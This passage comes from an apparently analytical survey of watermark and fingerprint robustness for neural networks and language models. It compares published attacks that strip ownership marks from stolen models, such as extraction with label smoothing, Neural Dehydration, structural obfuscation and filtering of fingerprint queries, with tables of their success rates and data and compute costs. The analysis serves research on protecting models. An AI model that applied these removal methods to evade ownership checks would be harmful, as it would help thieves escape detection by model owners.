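Forgery may not require the key either. Caragata (2015), in *On the Security of a Revised Fragile Watermarking Scheme*, examined an image watermark meant to reveal tampering. The hidden bit in each pixel depended on a secret key, the pixel's position and seven bits of its value, so each position had only 2⁷ = 128 cases under a given key. An attacker who had 128 chosen images marked could learn the right bit for every case and put a valid mark on a doctored picture, whatever the size of the key. Batorski, Spurek and Swoboda (2026), in *Pin It on Anyone*, changed the account number hidden in watermarked text without the provider's key.

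A marked model can also reveal part of its key. A good cipher's output reveals nothing useful about the key, but a marked model must differ from an unmarked one in its weights or behaviour so that the owner can detect the mark. The thief can study the model for as long as it is worth stealing. Lukas and colleagues tested some attacks that reconstruct a trigger from the model itself. In a scheme like Content, where all the triggers share one patch, a successful reconstruction would expose most of the secret.

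The most practical difference from encryption arises when the owner accuses someone of theft. Two people who exchange encrypted messages never have to show anyone their key, but a model owner has to prove that the mark is there. In the procedure of Riaño and colleagues, the owner reveals the complete key to a verifier, who checks it against the earlier commitment and uses it to test the suspect model. Anyone else who has a copy of the model and learns the key can target exactly the neurons that carry the mark. Adi and colleagues call their basic scheme "privately verifiable", and such a check is safe only if the verifier keeps the secret.

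Checking a model through queries also exposes the triggers to the thief, who runs the service that receives them. A thief who recognised them could block them or train the model to answer them normally. Zero-knowledge proofs, which can prove some facts about a secret without revealing it, can keep the key from a judge, but they do not hide queries from the server that has to answer them.

An owner could save part of the trigger set for later disputes, but the evidence in each one would be weaker. Suppose the model has ten classes, the triggers behave independently, and the owner wants less than a one-in-a-million chance of flagging a model that wasn't stolen. With all 100 triggers, 28 matches are enough. If the owner divides them into five batches of 20, each batch needs 11 matches, so the share of triggers that must still work in the stolen copy rises from 28% to 55%. The full set would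 normally identify a copy that still gave the assigned label for 40% of the triggers, but a batch of 20 would usually miss it.

*Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a way for the owner to keep making new triggers. The owner digitally signs each trigger with a key that nobody else has. A verifying circuit runs alongside the network and switches the output to a planned wrong label only if the signature is valid. A third-party auditor carries out the check. Someone who sees the signed triggers cannot sign others, so the owner can bring new ones to the next dispute. The signature does not by itself stop a thief who has the weights from disabling the circuit.

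An owner who reveals a key in court loses little if the accused thief holds the only stolen copy, since the key is no longer needed, but if the model has leaked widely, the first case may warn every other thief. The owner can still use the same public scheme with new keys for later models. An owner who had relied on a secret scheme would have to explain the scheme to the court too, and every model marked with it would then lose its protection.

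## Experiments on what knowing the scheme is worth

Kerckhoffs' principle does not estimate how much protection a watermark loses when the thief knows the scheme. To measure that, researchers must compare two thieves with the same model, data and computing power, only one of whom knows how the watermark works. Lee and colleagues examined 11 trigger-set schemes and found that none of the original studies had considered a thief who adapts the attack to the scheme.

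### The same attacks with and without the scheme

Lee and colleagues published their own comparison in 2021 and revised it in 2023. They applied the 11 schemes to small image classifiers for five image datasets, which gave 55 watermarked models. Both thieves have the model's weights and half of the standard test images, none of which the owner used for training. The adaptive thief also knows how the scheme makes its triggers and uses imitation triggers to target the watermark. Because the owner's labels are secret, this thief has to prepare imitations for every class, which takes 3 to 12 minutes per class, or 5 to 20 hours for a model with a hundred classes.

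The table shows the watermark accuracy, in per cent, after each thief fine-tuned the models for CIFAR-10 and for GTSRB, a collection of traffic-sign photographs. Abstract is the scheme of Adi and colleagues, and Adv is Frontier Stitching. Noise is like Content but covers the pictures with random noise instead of a patch. Unrelated uses trigger pictures that have nothing to do with the model's task.

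| Scheme | CIFAR-10, scheme unknown | CIFAR-10, scheme known | GTSRB, scheme unknown | GTSRB, scheme known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 24.54 | 26.92 | 0.36 | 53.96 |
| Noise | 99.14 | 3.78 | 84.46 | 5.63 |
| Unrelated | 99.10 | 17.26 | 100 | 99.77 |
| Mark | 3.86 | 8.02 | 8.95 | 25.87 |
| Abstract | 60 | 54 | 51 | 83 |
| Adv | 24 | 12 | 79 | 8 |
| Passport | 14 | 17 | 43 | 43 |
| Encoder | 20 | 20.60 | 4.08 | 7.14 |
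| Exp | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSigns | 8 | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| Entangled | 4.57 | 1.48 | 27.34 | 33.59 |

Before any attack, most of these marks had a watermark accuracy at or near 100%. The main exception was Entangled, which had only 15.54% on CIFAR-10.

Knowing the scheme made the largest difference where the uninformed attack had failed. On CIFAR-10, ordinary fine-tuning left the Noise mark almost untouched at 99.14%, while the thief who knew the scheme reduced it to 3.78%. For the Unrelated mark, the corresponding figures were 99.10% and 17.26%. For the other nine schemes on that dataset, knowledge changed the result by 12 points at most, and six of the marks survived slightly better against the informed thief. Lee and colleagues found that trigger images had to change more before the model gave them another label under Noise and Unrelated than under two of the weakest schemes. That may explain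 why general retraining rarely removed these two marks while a targeted attack often did.

The informed thief did worse than the uninformed one against the Content mark on GTSRB, cutting it only to 53.96%, compared with 0.36%. Lee and colleagues attribute this to poor imitations of the owner's triggers. Their method could produce convincing noise patterns, but it was poor at reproducing a picture with a particular patch in it, so the informed thief trained the model to forget images that were not much like the triggers. This explains why the knowledge didn't help, but it is less clear why the mark survived so much better than it did under plain fine-tuning.

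Knowing the scheme could not hurt a thief who could tell which attack had worked better, because an informed thief can also run the uninformed attack. But without the key, the thief cannot measure which surrogate model has lost the watermark. In this experiment, a thief who trusted the more sophisticated attack would have chosen the worse surrogate.

Whether that choice matters depends on the owner's decision threshold. Lee and colleagues use 80% in their summary of the results, which favours the thief, so both attacks on Content count as successful removals. At a threshold of 28 matches in 100, as in the earlier example, the owner would recognise the informed thief's copy but miss the other.

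Across all 55 models, knowing the scheme barely changed the total number of marks removed. With a threshold of 10%, fine-tuning removed 19 marks for the uninformed thief without lowering the model's accuracy by more than five points, and a count of the published results gives 20 for the informed thief. With a threshold of 80%, the figures are 36 and 39. At this higher threshold, the informed attack removed six marks that had survived the ordinary attack, but it failed on three models where the ordinary one had worked, either because the mark survived or because the model lost too much accuracy. A thief who could always pick the better attack would have removed 42.

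The other attacks show similarly modest gains from knowledge of the scheme. At the 10% threshold, extraction removed 16 marks without that knowledge and 18 with it. Pruning was weak in both cases, taking only seven of the 55 marks below 80% without that knowledge and five more with it.

The settings of an attack could matter more than knowledge of the scheme. The Unrelated mark on GTSRB stood at 99.77% after the informed attack. When Lee and colleagues left out the extra pictures they had added to preserve the model's accuracy, the same attack reduced the mark to 0%, and the model was as accurate as before. They also found that at least five of the 11 schemes failed against types of attack that the schemes' own designers had already tried, so those designers' tests had been too weak, whatever they assumed about the thief's knowledge.

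### Choosing an attack to fit the scheme

In 2021, Lukas and colleagues asked whether any scheme would withstand a thief who knows it and can choose among many attacks. They tested eleven schemes, including some that mark the weights, on CIFAR-10 and the much larger ImageNet. As in the game described earlier, the thief knows the scheme but not the owner's settings, and each side picks the settings that serve it best.

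None of the eleven schemes was robust. On CIFAR-10, the thief could remove each mark and lose less than one percentage point of accuracy. On ImageNet, the thief lost three points removing the mark of the most resistant scheme, called Entangled in the previous experiment, and at most two points removing any of the others.

This design has no uninformed thief, so it can measure the value of knowledge only indirectly. Some of the attacks make sense only against a particular scheme, while others would be the same whatever the owner had done. Comparing the two kinds shows what a thief gains by knowing which scheme to expect.

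Lukas and colleagues designed three attacks around specific schemes. One exploits the public rule for reading Uchida's mark, and it was the only attack on the weights that removed the mark on both datasets. Extraction, which doesn't use the rule, also removed it. The thief could therefore succeed without knowing the scheme, but knowing it greatly reduced the data and computing needed. Another attack rearranges a network's internal features without changing its answers, and it defeated only DeepSigns.

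The third attack targeted DAWN, the scheme that gives a few false answers to customers' queries. Each false answer is tied to one exact image, so slightly different versions of that image usually get the correct answer. A thief who knows this can avoid learning the false answers. Lukas and colleagues report that no other attack removed DAWN on CIFAR-10. This is their clearest case of the thief's knowledge deciding the outcome, although on ImageNet ordinary extraction was enough to remove DAWN.

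An attack can also work on schemes it wasn't designed for. The attack aimed at Uchida's reading rule removed DeepSigns on both datasets and the trigger set of Adi and colleagues on CIFAR-10. However, two attacks from earlier research designed for trigger sets often weakened such marks without removing them. A thief who misidentifies the scheme may therefore still succeed, but knowing the scheme doesn't guarantee finding an attack that works.

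### Attacks that make the scheme irrelevant

Lukas and colleagues call an attack "dominant" if it removes the watermark whichever scheme the owner chose and however the owner configured it. A thief with such an attack needs to know the scheme only to find another attack that takes fewer resources.

No single attack was dominant on ImageNet. The closest was transfer learning, a form of extraction in which the thief starts from a network already trained for another task. It failed against two schemes, Noise and Blackmarks, and removed the other nine marks. If a thief considered all eleven schemes equally likely and had time for only one attack, transfer learning would succeed with a probability of 9/11, or 82%, and learning the scheme would add the remaining 18 percentage points.

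Combining transfer learning with label smoothing, which trains a model to be less certain of its answers, closed this gap. Lukas and colleagues report that the combination removed all eleven marks on both datasets and left the models accurate. It mainly requires a pretrained network and plenty of unlabelled data like the owner's, so a thief can use these resources instead of knowledge of the scheme.

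The evidence is weaker for DAWN than for the other ten schemes because Lukas and colleagues contradict themselves about whether transfer learning alone removes it on CIFAR-10. They write that transfer learning alone was already dominant on that dataset, but their detailed results list DAWN as surviving it, which fits their statement that only the tailored attack removed DAWN there. The combined attack may have removed DAWN even if transfer learning alone did not.

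"Dominant" also applies only to the eleven schemes in the study. An owner could design a new scheme to withstand transfer learning and label smoothing, and a thief who kept using the combination would not know it had stopped working.

A thief can also leave the mark in place and try to recognise the owner's test queries. Lee and colleagues examined a thief who screens every incoming picture and answers at random when one looks unusual. This requires examples of ordinary pictures but no knowledge of the scheme. On an even mixture of triggers and ordinary pictures, the screen classified at least 85% of pictures correctly for 38 of the 55 models. Exp's triggers were the hardest to detect because they come from the same kind of pictures as the training data, but Exp was also among the easiest marks to remove by fine-tuning.

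### Disguising the weights

Marks in the weights need a separate test because the owner reads them from inside the model. In *Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation*, Yan, Pan and colleagues (2023) assumed a thief who has the weights but no data, does no training, and knows nothing about how the owner embeds or reads the mark. They argue that owners usually keep these algorithms secret until a dispute begins.

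An informed thief can do anything an ignorant thief can. A study that proposes a watermark should therefore assume that the thief knows the scheme, because resisting an ignorant thief is a weak basis for calling a watermark robust. A study that proposes an attack makes its strongest case by assuming an ignorant thief, since the attack will then also work for an informed one.

The attack adds neurons to the network in groups whose effects cancel out, so the model's answer to every input stays exactly the same. But the owner's procedure for reading the watermark requires weights to be in particular places. In Uchida's scheme, for example, the altered layer has more weights than the key has columns. Yan and colleagues tested nine schemes, and eight of the reading procedures could not run on the altered models.

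They then let the owner attempt a simple repair, discarding the neurons with the smallest weights until the layer was the right size, but this did not restore the marks. In most cases, adding fewer than 5% extra neurons pushed the errors in the recovered message past the decision threshold. In a marked image generator, at most 55.86% of the bits still matched, only slightly better than guessing. The models' performance did not change, and the classifier with Uchida's mark was 91.55% accurate before and after.

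This thief does not need to know which of the nine schemes the owner used, because all nine read the mark from fixed positions in the network. The attack does not work against a trigger set, because the altered model gives exactly the same outputs on the triggers as before. An owner who had used both kinds of mark could still identify the copy through queries. So the thief benefits from knowing the general type of mark, even without knowing the scheme.

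The mark is also disguised rather than destroyed. Yan and colleagues found that a defender could restore it only with access to the original marked model. Most owners would have kept a copy, so they could meet this condition.

A 2026 reply by Jiang, Yu and colleagues, *Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!*, removed the condition. Its method relies on the thief having to leave the model's answers unchanged. A thief who adds neurons to one layer must therefore adjust every later layer that uses their output to compensate. This leaves a consistent pattern of redundancy, which the owner can find by running a small set of inputs through the suspect model, without the original model or a record of the thief's changes. In tests on modern image networks, the method restored all the marks without reducing accuracy, even when the thief had combined several versions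 of the disguise.

The 2023 result therefore no longer shows that a thief who doesn't know the scheme can permanently remove these nine marks. But the reply assumes that the thief adds neurons and preserves the model's function, and it guarantees a consistent pattern only under those conditions. The method also cannot handle certain kinds of layer, including the attention layers found in most language models, so the results for image networks do not carry over to those models.

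### Language models with a public fingerprinting method

For language models, *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* comes closest to Kerckhoffs' assumption. The thief knows the whole fingerprinting protocol and can run it, but does not know the owner's random choices. The researchers tested ten recent schemes on models with roughly one to eight billion parameters. They measured an attack's success as the share of fingerprint queries that no longer identified the model, and checked that the model still did well on four standard benchmarks.

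They sorted the schemes by the weaknesses they share and matched the attack to the weakness.

| Kind of fingerprint | Schemes tested | Weakness | Queries that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised answer | 6 | The owner checks for set wording, and the model is often unusually sure of it | 100% for five schemes, 94% for one |
| Optimised query | 3 | The query does not look like natural language | 100% |
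| Statistical bias in wording | 1 | The bias also appears outside its intended subject | 65% |

MergePrint, counted here among the optimised queries, also relies on a memorised answer. According to the abstract, the attacks can bypass all ten schemes completely, but the results support this for only eight. Some of the 100% success rates also depend on how strictly the owner compares answers. Chain&Hash plants a randomly chosen word as the answer to an unusual question. The attack defeated every query when the owner required the response to begin with that word, and 95% of queries when the owner accepted the word anywhere in the response.

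Those last five points could be important because the test used 128 fingerprints, so a 95% success rate for the attack leaves about six correct answers. An unrelated model would be very unlikely to answer six questions with the secret, randomly chosen word assigned to each. An owner who declared a match after three or four correct answers could still identify the copy, even though the attack had worked on nearly all the queries.

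The study does not test a thief who lacks the protocol, so it cannot give paired figures like those for image classifiers. But its results suggest that much of the knowledge useful to a thief is general. One method of filtering out unnatural queries defeated all three schemes that depend on them, with virtually no loss in usefulness, so a thief would not need to know which of the three the owner had used.

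In the remaining scheme, public knowledge helped the thief learn part of the secret. The owner trains the model to favour secret word combinations when it answers questions on a chosen subject, such as health. About 35% of the texts that the model wrote from unrelated prompts showed traces of this preference. The thief could use these traces to infer some of the favoured combinations and suppress them. The attack defeated 65% of the owner's queries, while the model kept about 92% of its usefulness.

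### Three levels of knowledge about one fingerprint

In *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) varied the thief's knowledge while keeping the fingerprint the same. Their method, LLMPrint, leaves the model unchanged. The owner searches for prompts that make the model slightly prefer to start its answer with one word rather than another, such as "cat" rather than "dog". Each prompt begins with the same instruction to output a random word and ends with an optimised string of tokens. The owner prepares 300 of these prompts and declares a suspect model a copy if it shares enough of the preferences.

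LLMPrint worked well against ordinary changes to a model. Using only text output, it recognised 94.4% of the models derived from Llama-3-8B by further training, and it produced no false positives. Hu and colleagues then considered thieves who retrain the model to reverse its preferences. They call the three levels of attack black-box, gray-box and white-box, terms that here describe how much the thief knows about the fingerprint. The percentages for these attacks are shares of the models that LLMPrint had recognised beforehand.

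| What the thief knows | What stays secret | Models still recognised |
|---|---|---|
| The general method | The opening instruction, the search settings and the word pairs | 96.7% |
| The method, the opening instruction and the search settings | The word pairs and the finished prompts | 16.7% |
| Everything, including the word pairs and the finished prompts | Nothing | 0% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that LLMPrint is strongly robust, but their results support this only against the least informed thief. The result in the bottom row is expected, because that thief has the key. The middle row is the relevant one under Kerckhoffs' principle, and it shows that five out of six models escaped recognition. The paper reports detection rates for these attacks but not the quality of the altered models, some of which may have become less useful.

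The thieves in the top and middle rows lack the owner's word pairs, and each invents 300 of their own. They differ only in one short instruction and some search settings. Hu and colleagues consider it unrealistic for a thief to know the instruction, but they print it in full in their paper and have released their code. A thief who reads both would be at the middle level against any owner who used the published version. The settings are not part of a key either, by the test described earlier.

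An owner could try to make the instruction part of the key by drawing a new one at random for each model. The top row suggests this might work, because an instruction with a similar meaning but different wording gave the thief little help. However, that thief also used different search settings, so the experiment does not show which difference protected the fingerprint. Finding out would take another test in which the thief knows the settings but not the instruction.

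LLMPrint also checks the claim that optimised queries are inherently easy to filter. Its prompts were optimised with the same technique as those in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, yet 80.7% of them passed a filter for unnatural text, and those that passed were enough to recognise most copies. The two studies' filters were not equally strong, though. LLMPrint's filter used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to judge how natural each prompt looked, with the limit set so that 99.9% of a sample of exam questions passed. The other study got its cleanest results with a newer model, and nobody has shown how LLMPrint's prompts would fare against a filter designed to catch them.

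## How much data the thief holds

A thief who knows the watermarking scheme still needs examples to train on. Lee and colleagues gave their informed and uninformed thieves the same pictures, so their comparison doesn't show how either would have done with fewer. Other researchers have given the thief anything from the owner's entire training set to no data at all.

### Kinds of data

In-distribution data is data of the kind the model was trained on. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, that means small pictures of the same ten classes of object, with or without correct labels. Transfer data could come from CIFAR-100, which has different classes.

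A thief can often do without correct labels, because the stolen model can label data. Lukas and colleagues found that the marked model's own predictions can replace correct labels in most attacks. Their models would mislabel some new pictures, since they were 94.20% accurate on CIFAR-10 and 75.48% on ImageNet, but a surrogate only has to match the stolen model, including its mistakes. Some forms of fine-tuning do need correct labels, because a model trained on its own answers has no error to correct. The stolen model's answers can also carry the watermark, as DAWN's false answers do.

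The source of the pictures matters much more. Lukas and colleagues tested a thief who had 1.7 million pictures from Open Images, a general collection, and none from the owner's distribution. That is 34 times the size of the CIFAR-10 training set. Yet the surrogate models for CIFAR-10 kept all seven of the trigger-set marks tested and lost only the three marks stored in the network's weights or internal activity. For ImageNet, the thief could not train an accurate surrogate. Another attack in the same study needed only about 5,000 in-distribution pictures for CIFAR-10, although it started from a pretrained network. Readers therefore learn little from a fraction unless they know which dataset it was taken from.

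In-distribution pictures may also be easier to get than papers assume when they allow the thief a fixed number. A thief who sells access to a stolen classifier receives new pictures from every customer, and the model labels them as part of the service.

### Published assumptions on one scale

Yao, Song and Jin (2025), in *Hashed Watermark as a Filter*, assume a thief who has the original training data but limited computing power. Lu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Dehydration*, assume thieves who have only a small sample or no data. The table converts these and the other assumptions to numbers of CIFAR-10 pictures, and its last column compares the number of in-distribution pictures with the 50,000 in the training set.

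| Study and attack | In-distribution pictures | Other pictures | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues, all attacks | 50,000, labelled | None | 100% |
| Lukas and colleagues, most forms of extraction | 50,000, unlabelled | None | 100% |
| Lukas and colleagues, altering the weights | About 16,700, labelled for some attacks | None | 33% |
| Lee and colleagues, all attacks | 5,000 from the test set | Some from CIFAR-100 | 10% |
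| Lu and colleagues, in-distribution thief | 1,000, labelled | None | 2% |
| Lu and colleagues, transfer thief | None | 2,000 from CIFAR-100, unlabelled | 0% |
| Lu and colleagues, thief without data | None | None | 0% |

Lee and colleagues give the thief half of the test set, which is a tenth the size of the training set. That provides 500 pictures per class for CIFAR-10, but only 50 for CIFAR-100 and 25 for TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. Extraction lost too much accuracy on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, so some of the watermarks that survived there may have done so because the thief had too few pictures.

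Yao and colleagues propose a watermark, and Lu and colleagues propose an attack. As with knowledge of the scheme, each group chose the thief that makes the test of its own method harder. But a threat model makes a test harder only to the extent that the experiments apply it.

Yao and colleagues grant the thief data from the original task, but their main fine-tuning and overwriting tests did not use it. They marked a classifier for one dataset and then retrained it for another, for example from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10. After fine-tuning, all the bits of the mark were still readable in every such test. This is good evidence that the mark would survive a thief who wants to adapt the model to a new task. It is weaker evidence that the mark would survive the thief in their threat model, who could keep the original task and use the original pictures to repair any damage done while attacking the mark.

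### How much data extraction needs

Lukas and colleagues measured how the accuracy of an extracted model depends on the number of unlabelled in-distribution pictures the thief has. They compared retraining, which starts from an untrained network, with transfer learning, which starts from a pretrained one. The table shows how many pictures each needed to keep the loss of accuracy within their limit of five points.

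| Dataset and attack | Pictures needed | Share of the training set | Pictures per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, retraining | About 20,000 | 40% | 2,000 |
| CIFAR-10, transfer learning | About 5,000 | 10% | 500 |
| ImageNet, either attack | At least 500,000 of 1.28 million | 39% | 500 |

Transfer learning needed about the same number of pictures per class for ImageNet as for CIFAR-10, although this was four times as large a share of the training set. The pretrained network greatly reduced the data needed on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet it no longer improved accuracy once the thief had more than 250,000 pictures.

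These figures are minimums for training an accurate surrogate, but a removal attack must also remove the mark. The experiment measured accuracy at different amounts of data, but not how much of each mark remained. A thief with 5,000 pictures could therefore obtain a useful CIFAR-10 model, but might not remove all eleven marks.

Attacks that alter the weights start from a model that already works, so they need less data. With a third of the training set, they removed every mark on CIFAR-10 and every mark except Entangled on ImageNet, though a thief facing DAWN had to extract the model first. Lukas and colleagues did not test these attacks with less data, so a thief might need less than a third.

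### Removal with 1,000 pictures or none

Lu and colleagues designed Neural Dehydration for a thief who has the weights and knows that the model is watermarked, but doesn't know the scheme. Because the owner trained the model to memorise its triggers, the weights hold traces of them. The thief can use these traces to build rough substitutes for the triggers, then make the model forget the substitutes. The thief's own pictures mainly keep the model accurate during this process, so a small number can be enough.

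When all the triggers in a scheme share one label, the thief can also use part of the reconstructed material in place of ordinary pictures, and so needs no data. Lu and colleagues tested five schemes of this kind and five in which the labels vary.

They counted a mark as removed if the owner's test failed and the model kept at least 90% of its original accuracy. Lukas and colleagues use a five-point limit on accuracy loss, which is stricter for these models. The table applies both rules to the published CIFAR-10 results.

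| What the thief has | Schemes tested | Removed, with 90% of accuracy kept | Removed, with at most five points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 labelled CIFAR-10 pictures | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| 2,000 unlabelled CIFAR-100 pictures | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| No pictures | 5 | 5 | 4 |

Lu and colleagues report that the thief with CIFAR-100 pictures removed the watermarks from nine models, but one of those models kept only 89.9% of its accuracy. The mark that clearly survived was the abstract-image trigger set of Adi and colleagues. With 1,000 in-distribution pictures, the thief reduced it to about 13 matches in 100, just under the threshold of 14.25. With 2,000 pictures from CIFAR-100, about 31 matches remained, enough to identify the copy even under the one-in-a-million rule described earlier. Lu and colleagues suggest that the CIFAR-100 pictures activate some of the same neurons as the abstract images, so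 training on them may help preserve the mark.

The attack was much less successful on CIFAR-100 models. Lu and colleagues describe the results there as similar, but their figures show that seven of the ten marks stayed above the threshold when the thief had 1,000 in-distribution pictures. About 22 of the 100 abstract-image triggers still worked, whereas an unmarked model would match one by chance, and the model's accuracy fell from 75.6% to 64.8%. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, four of the ten marks stayed above the threshold, most of them only just. The attack may have done worse on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10 partly because 1,000 pictures, which are 2% of either training set, provide only ten examples per class for CIFAR-100 but 100 for CIFAR-10.

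Older attacks did worse with so little data. Lu and colleagues tried five of them on CIFAR-10 with the same 1,000 pictures, and none removed more than two of the ten marks while keeping 90% of the accuracy. One of these attacks was based on REFIT, a fine-tuning attack that Chen and colleagues designed for thieves with limited data. It removed two marks, Content and Unrelated.

That test may understate what REFIT can do. According to Lee and colleagues, its designers used the marked model to label arbitrary extra pictures and added elastic weight consolidation, which discourages changes to the weights most important for the original task. Both techniques help a thief who has little data. Lu and colleagues, in describing the attack, mention only a schedule for how strongly each training step changes the weights.

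Another of the five attacks, Regularization, also appears in the study by Lukas and colleagues, which allows a rough comparison between having a third of the data and having 2%. The attack fine-tunes the model harshly enough to damage it, then trains it further to repair the damage. Both studies tested it on six of the same watermarking schemes. With a third of the CIFAR-10 training set, it removed four of the six marks with an acceptable loss of accuracy. With 2%, it removed none, and the models' accuracy fell to between 55% and 83%. The two studies also used different networks, but the result is what one would expect if the thief had too few pictures to repair the damage.

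An owner can make the thief more dependent on data by using more triggers. When Lu and colleagues enlarged the trigger set of Entangled from 100 to 1,000, about 28% of the triggers still worked after an attack with limited data, well above the threshold. The larger set reduced the marked model's accuracy from 94.0% to 90.3% before any attack. They expect that a thief with some suitable pictures could still remove the mark by adjusting the attack. If so, the larger set would protect only against thieves with very little data.

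### When more data does not help

Lu and colleagues also compared their attack with two forms of extraction at four levels of data. In the table, "extraction" is the ordinary kind, and "combined" is the mixture of transfer learning and label smoothing that Lukas and colleagues used to remove all eleven marks. Each cell gives the surrogate's accuracy on CIFAR-10, then its watermark accuracy, both in per cent. The watermark accuracy is rescaled so that 50 is the decision threshold and 100 is a perfect mark. A score of 49 therefore means that the mark narrowly fails the owner's test, not that half of the triggers still work.

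| Scheme | Share of the training data | Neural Dehydration | Extraction | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 2% | 93.1 / 5.7 | 46.5 / 24.6 | 45.5 / 14.2 |
| Noise | 5% | 93.3 / 10.4 | 62.1 / 88.7 | 56.6 / 5.7 |
| Noise | 10% | 93.4 / 8.5 | 72.4 / 18.0 | 65.6 / 5.7 |
| Noise | 33% | 94.0 / 8.5 | 86.3 / 81.1 | 78.5 / 33.1 |
| Entangled | 2% | 93.3 / 47.6 | 48.8 / 56.5 | 46.6 / 50.3 |
| Entangled | 5% | 93.1 / 48.7 | 58.7 / 55.0 | 56.0 / 49.2 |
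| Entangled | 10% | 93.3 / 49.7 | 70.1 / 48.2 | 66.3 / 49.2 |
| Entangled | 33% | 93.2 / 49.2 | 81.8 / 60.2 | 78.9 / 47.6 |
| Frontier Stitching | 2% | 88.1 / 44.3 | 48.0 / 44.9 | 45.8 / 45.5 |
| Frontier Stitching | 5% | 90.4 / 46.2 | 63.5 / 46.2 | 53.5 / 48.1 |
| Frontier Stitching | 10% | 91.2 / 46.8 | 71.8 / 46.8 | 67.4 / 48.7 |
| Frontier Stitching | 33% | 92.8 / 50.6 | 86.7 / 45.5 | 78.5 / 50.0 |

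The marked models were 93% to 94% accurate, so a surrogate needed about 84% or 85% accuracy to keep nine tenths of that. More data consistently made the extracted models more accurate, but only one of the 24 extraction results, ordinary extraction against Frontier Stitching with a third of the data, met both conditions for success. Neural Dehydration's surrogates were already accurate enough with 2% of the data.

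However, more data did not reliably weaken the marks. In ordinary extraction, the Noise mark scored 24.6, 88.7, 18.0 and 81.1 as the thief's data increased. All of its triggers share one noise pattern and one label, so a surrogate may learn nearly all of them or hardly any. There is only one figure for each amount of data, so we can't tell how much of the variation is chance. An extraction attack that removes a mark with one amount of data may not remove it with another. The minimums from Lukas and colleagues, which are based on accuracy alone, depend on the assumption that it will.

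Against Neural Dehydration, the Frontier Stitching mark became slightly stronger each time the thief had more data. With a third of the data, the mark scored 50.6, so the attack that had succeeded with 1,000 pictures failed with nearly 17,000. The number of triggers the copy matched rose from about 12 to 22 in 100, and the threshold was 21. The owner's test would therefore identify the copy, but the mark itself may not have survived any better. Frontier Stitching's triggers are slightly altered pictures with their true labels, so any improvement in the model's general accuracy could produce more matches.

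Extra data of the wrong kind can also preserve a mark. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, adding pictures from another dataset preserved the Unrelated mark on traffic signs.

### The one-third figure

Lu and colleagues write that the combined attack of Lukas and colleagues removed all the watermarks with one third of the training data. But Lukas and colleagues explain in the appendix to the extended version of their study that they gave two thirds of the training set to the owner and one third to the thief, except in extraction attacks, where the thief received the whole set without labels. Transfer learning, the main part of the combined attack, is an extraction attack, so it had all the pictures. The one-third figure is correct only for attacks that alter the weights. Lu and colleagues cite the shorter conference version, which may explain the difference.

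The correction means that in the bottom row for each scheme, at 33%, the combined attack had a third of the pictures that Lukas and colleagues had given it, so its failure there doesn't contradict their result. It also makes the contrast between the two attacks larger than Lu and colleagues suggest, because they compared their attack, which used 2% of the data, with a published attack that had used 100%.

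But the difference in data cannot explain all of the combined attack's poor accuracy. Lukas and colleagues found that transfer learning with roughly 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures could reach about 89% accuracy, within five points of the marked model. With the same number of pictures, Lu and colleagues' combined attack reached only 66% to 67%. It was also less accurate than ordinary extraction at every level of data, whereas Lukas and colleagues found that transfer learning clearly beat retraining on CIFAR-10. One possible reason is that Lu and colleagues used a less suitable pretrained network, or none. They don't identify a pretrained network when they discuss the comparison. The low figures are therefore weak evidence about how much data a well-equipped thief would need.

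### What a fraction means for a language model

The size of the CIFAR-10 training set is public, but the owner of a large language model often keeps its training data secret, so an outsider cannot work out what share of it a thief holds. Much of that data is public text, however, and a thief can collect more of the same kind from the web. The difference between having the owner's data and having similar data therefore matters much less for large language models than for models trained on a private collection of medical images.

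A percentage would be misleading even if the total were known. Suppose an owner trained a model on 10 trillion tokens. A thief allowed 2% of that data, a small share for CIFAR-10, would hold 200 billion tokens. A thief who fine-tuned the model on 10,000 examples of 500 tokens each would use 5 million tokens, equal to 0.00005% of the total. That percentage would mean practically no data for an image classifier, but a fine-tuning set of that size is ordinary.

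Language models also go through several stages of training, so "the training data" can refer to very different datasets. Yao and colleagues embedded their mark in GPT-2 while adapting it to E2E, a public collection of restaurant descriptions. The "original training datasets" in their threat model could mean E2E alone or also the far larger body of text on which OpenAI first trained GPT-2. A thief could easily have all of E2E but little of OpenAI's text.

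The curated questions and answers that owners use in the later stages of training are hard to collect. A thief can have the stolen model write them, much as the thief of an image classifier has it label pictures. Thieves without the weights can gather answers through ordinary queries, and their data is naturally measured by the number of exchanges, such as the 16 million in Anthropic's allegation.

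Recent fingerprint papers describe the thief in terms other than how much data it holds. Yang and colleagues allow "arbitrary post-processing", which, taken literally, sets no limit on data, and *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* restricts the other models a thief can use.

The experiments on LLMPrint by Hu and colleagues show that the content of a thief's data can matter more than the quantity. The fingerprint survived most ordinary further training but usually failed against thieves who knew its opening instruction and search settings. Those thieves had none of the owner's training data and made their own examples from the published method.

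## How much computing the thief can afford

A thief who has enough data for a removal attack still needs processors to run it. Some researchers simply call the thief's computing "limited", others count training steps, and a few give hours or prices.

### Removal as a share of training

Researchers usually express the cost of removing a watermark as a percentage of the cost of training an equally good, unmarked model from scratch. If they measure both on the same machine, its speed and rental price cancel out, so the percentage remains useful after hardware becomes faster and cheaper. It also compares the attack with the thief's main alternative, which is to train a new model. At 100%, a thief who had the training data could get an unmarked model for the same money.

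Lukas and colleagues, whose bands for fast, medium and slow attacks divide at 25% and 75% of the training time, timed everything on a single Tesla P100, a graphics processor that cost $0.43 an hour to rent in the cloud in 2021. For their ImageNet classifier, the two costs were

training from scratch: 100 hours × $0.43 = $43

transfer learning: 23 hours × $0.43 ≈ $10.

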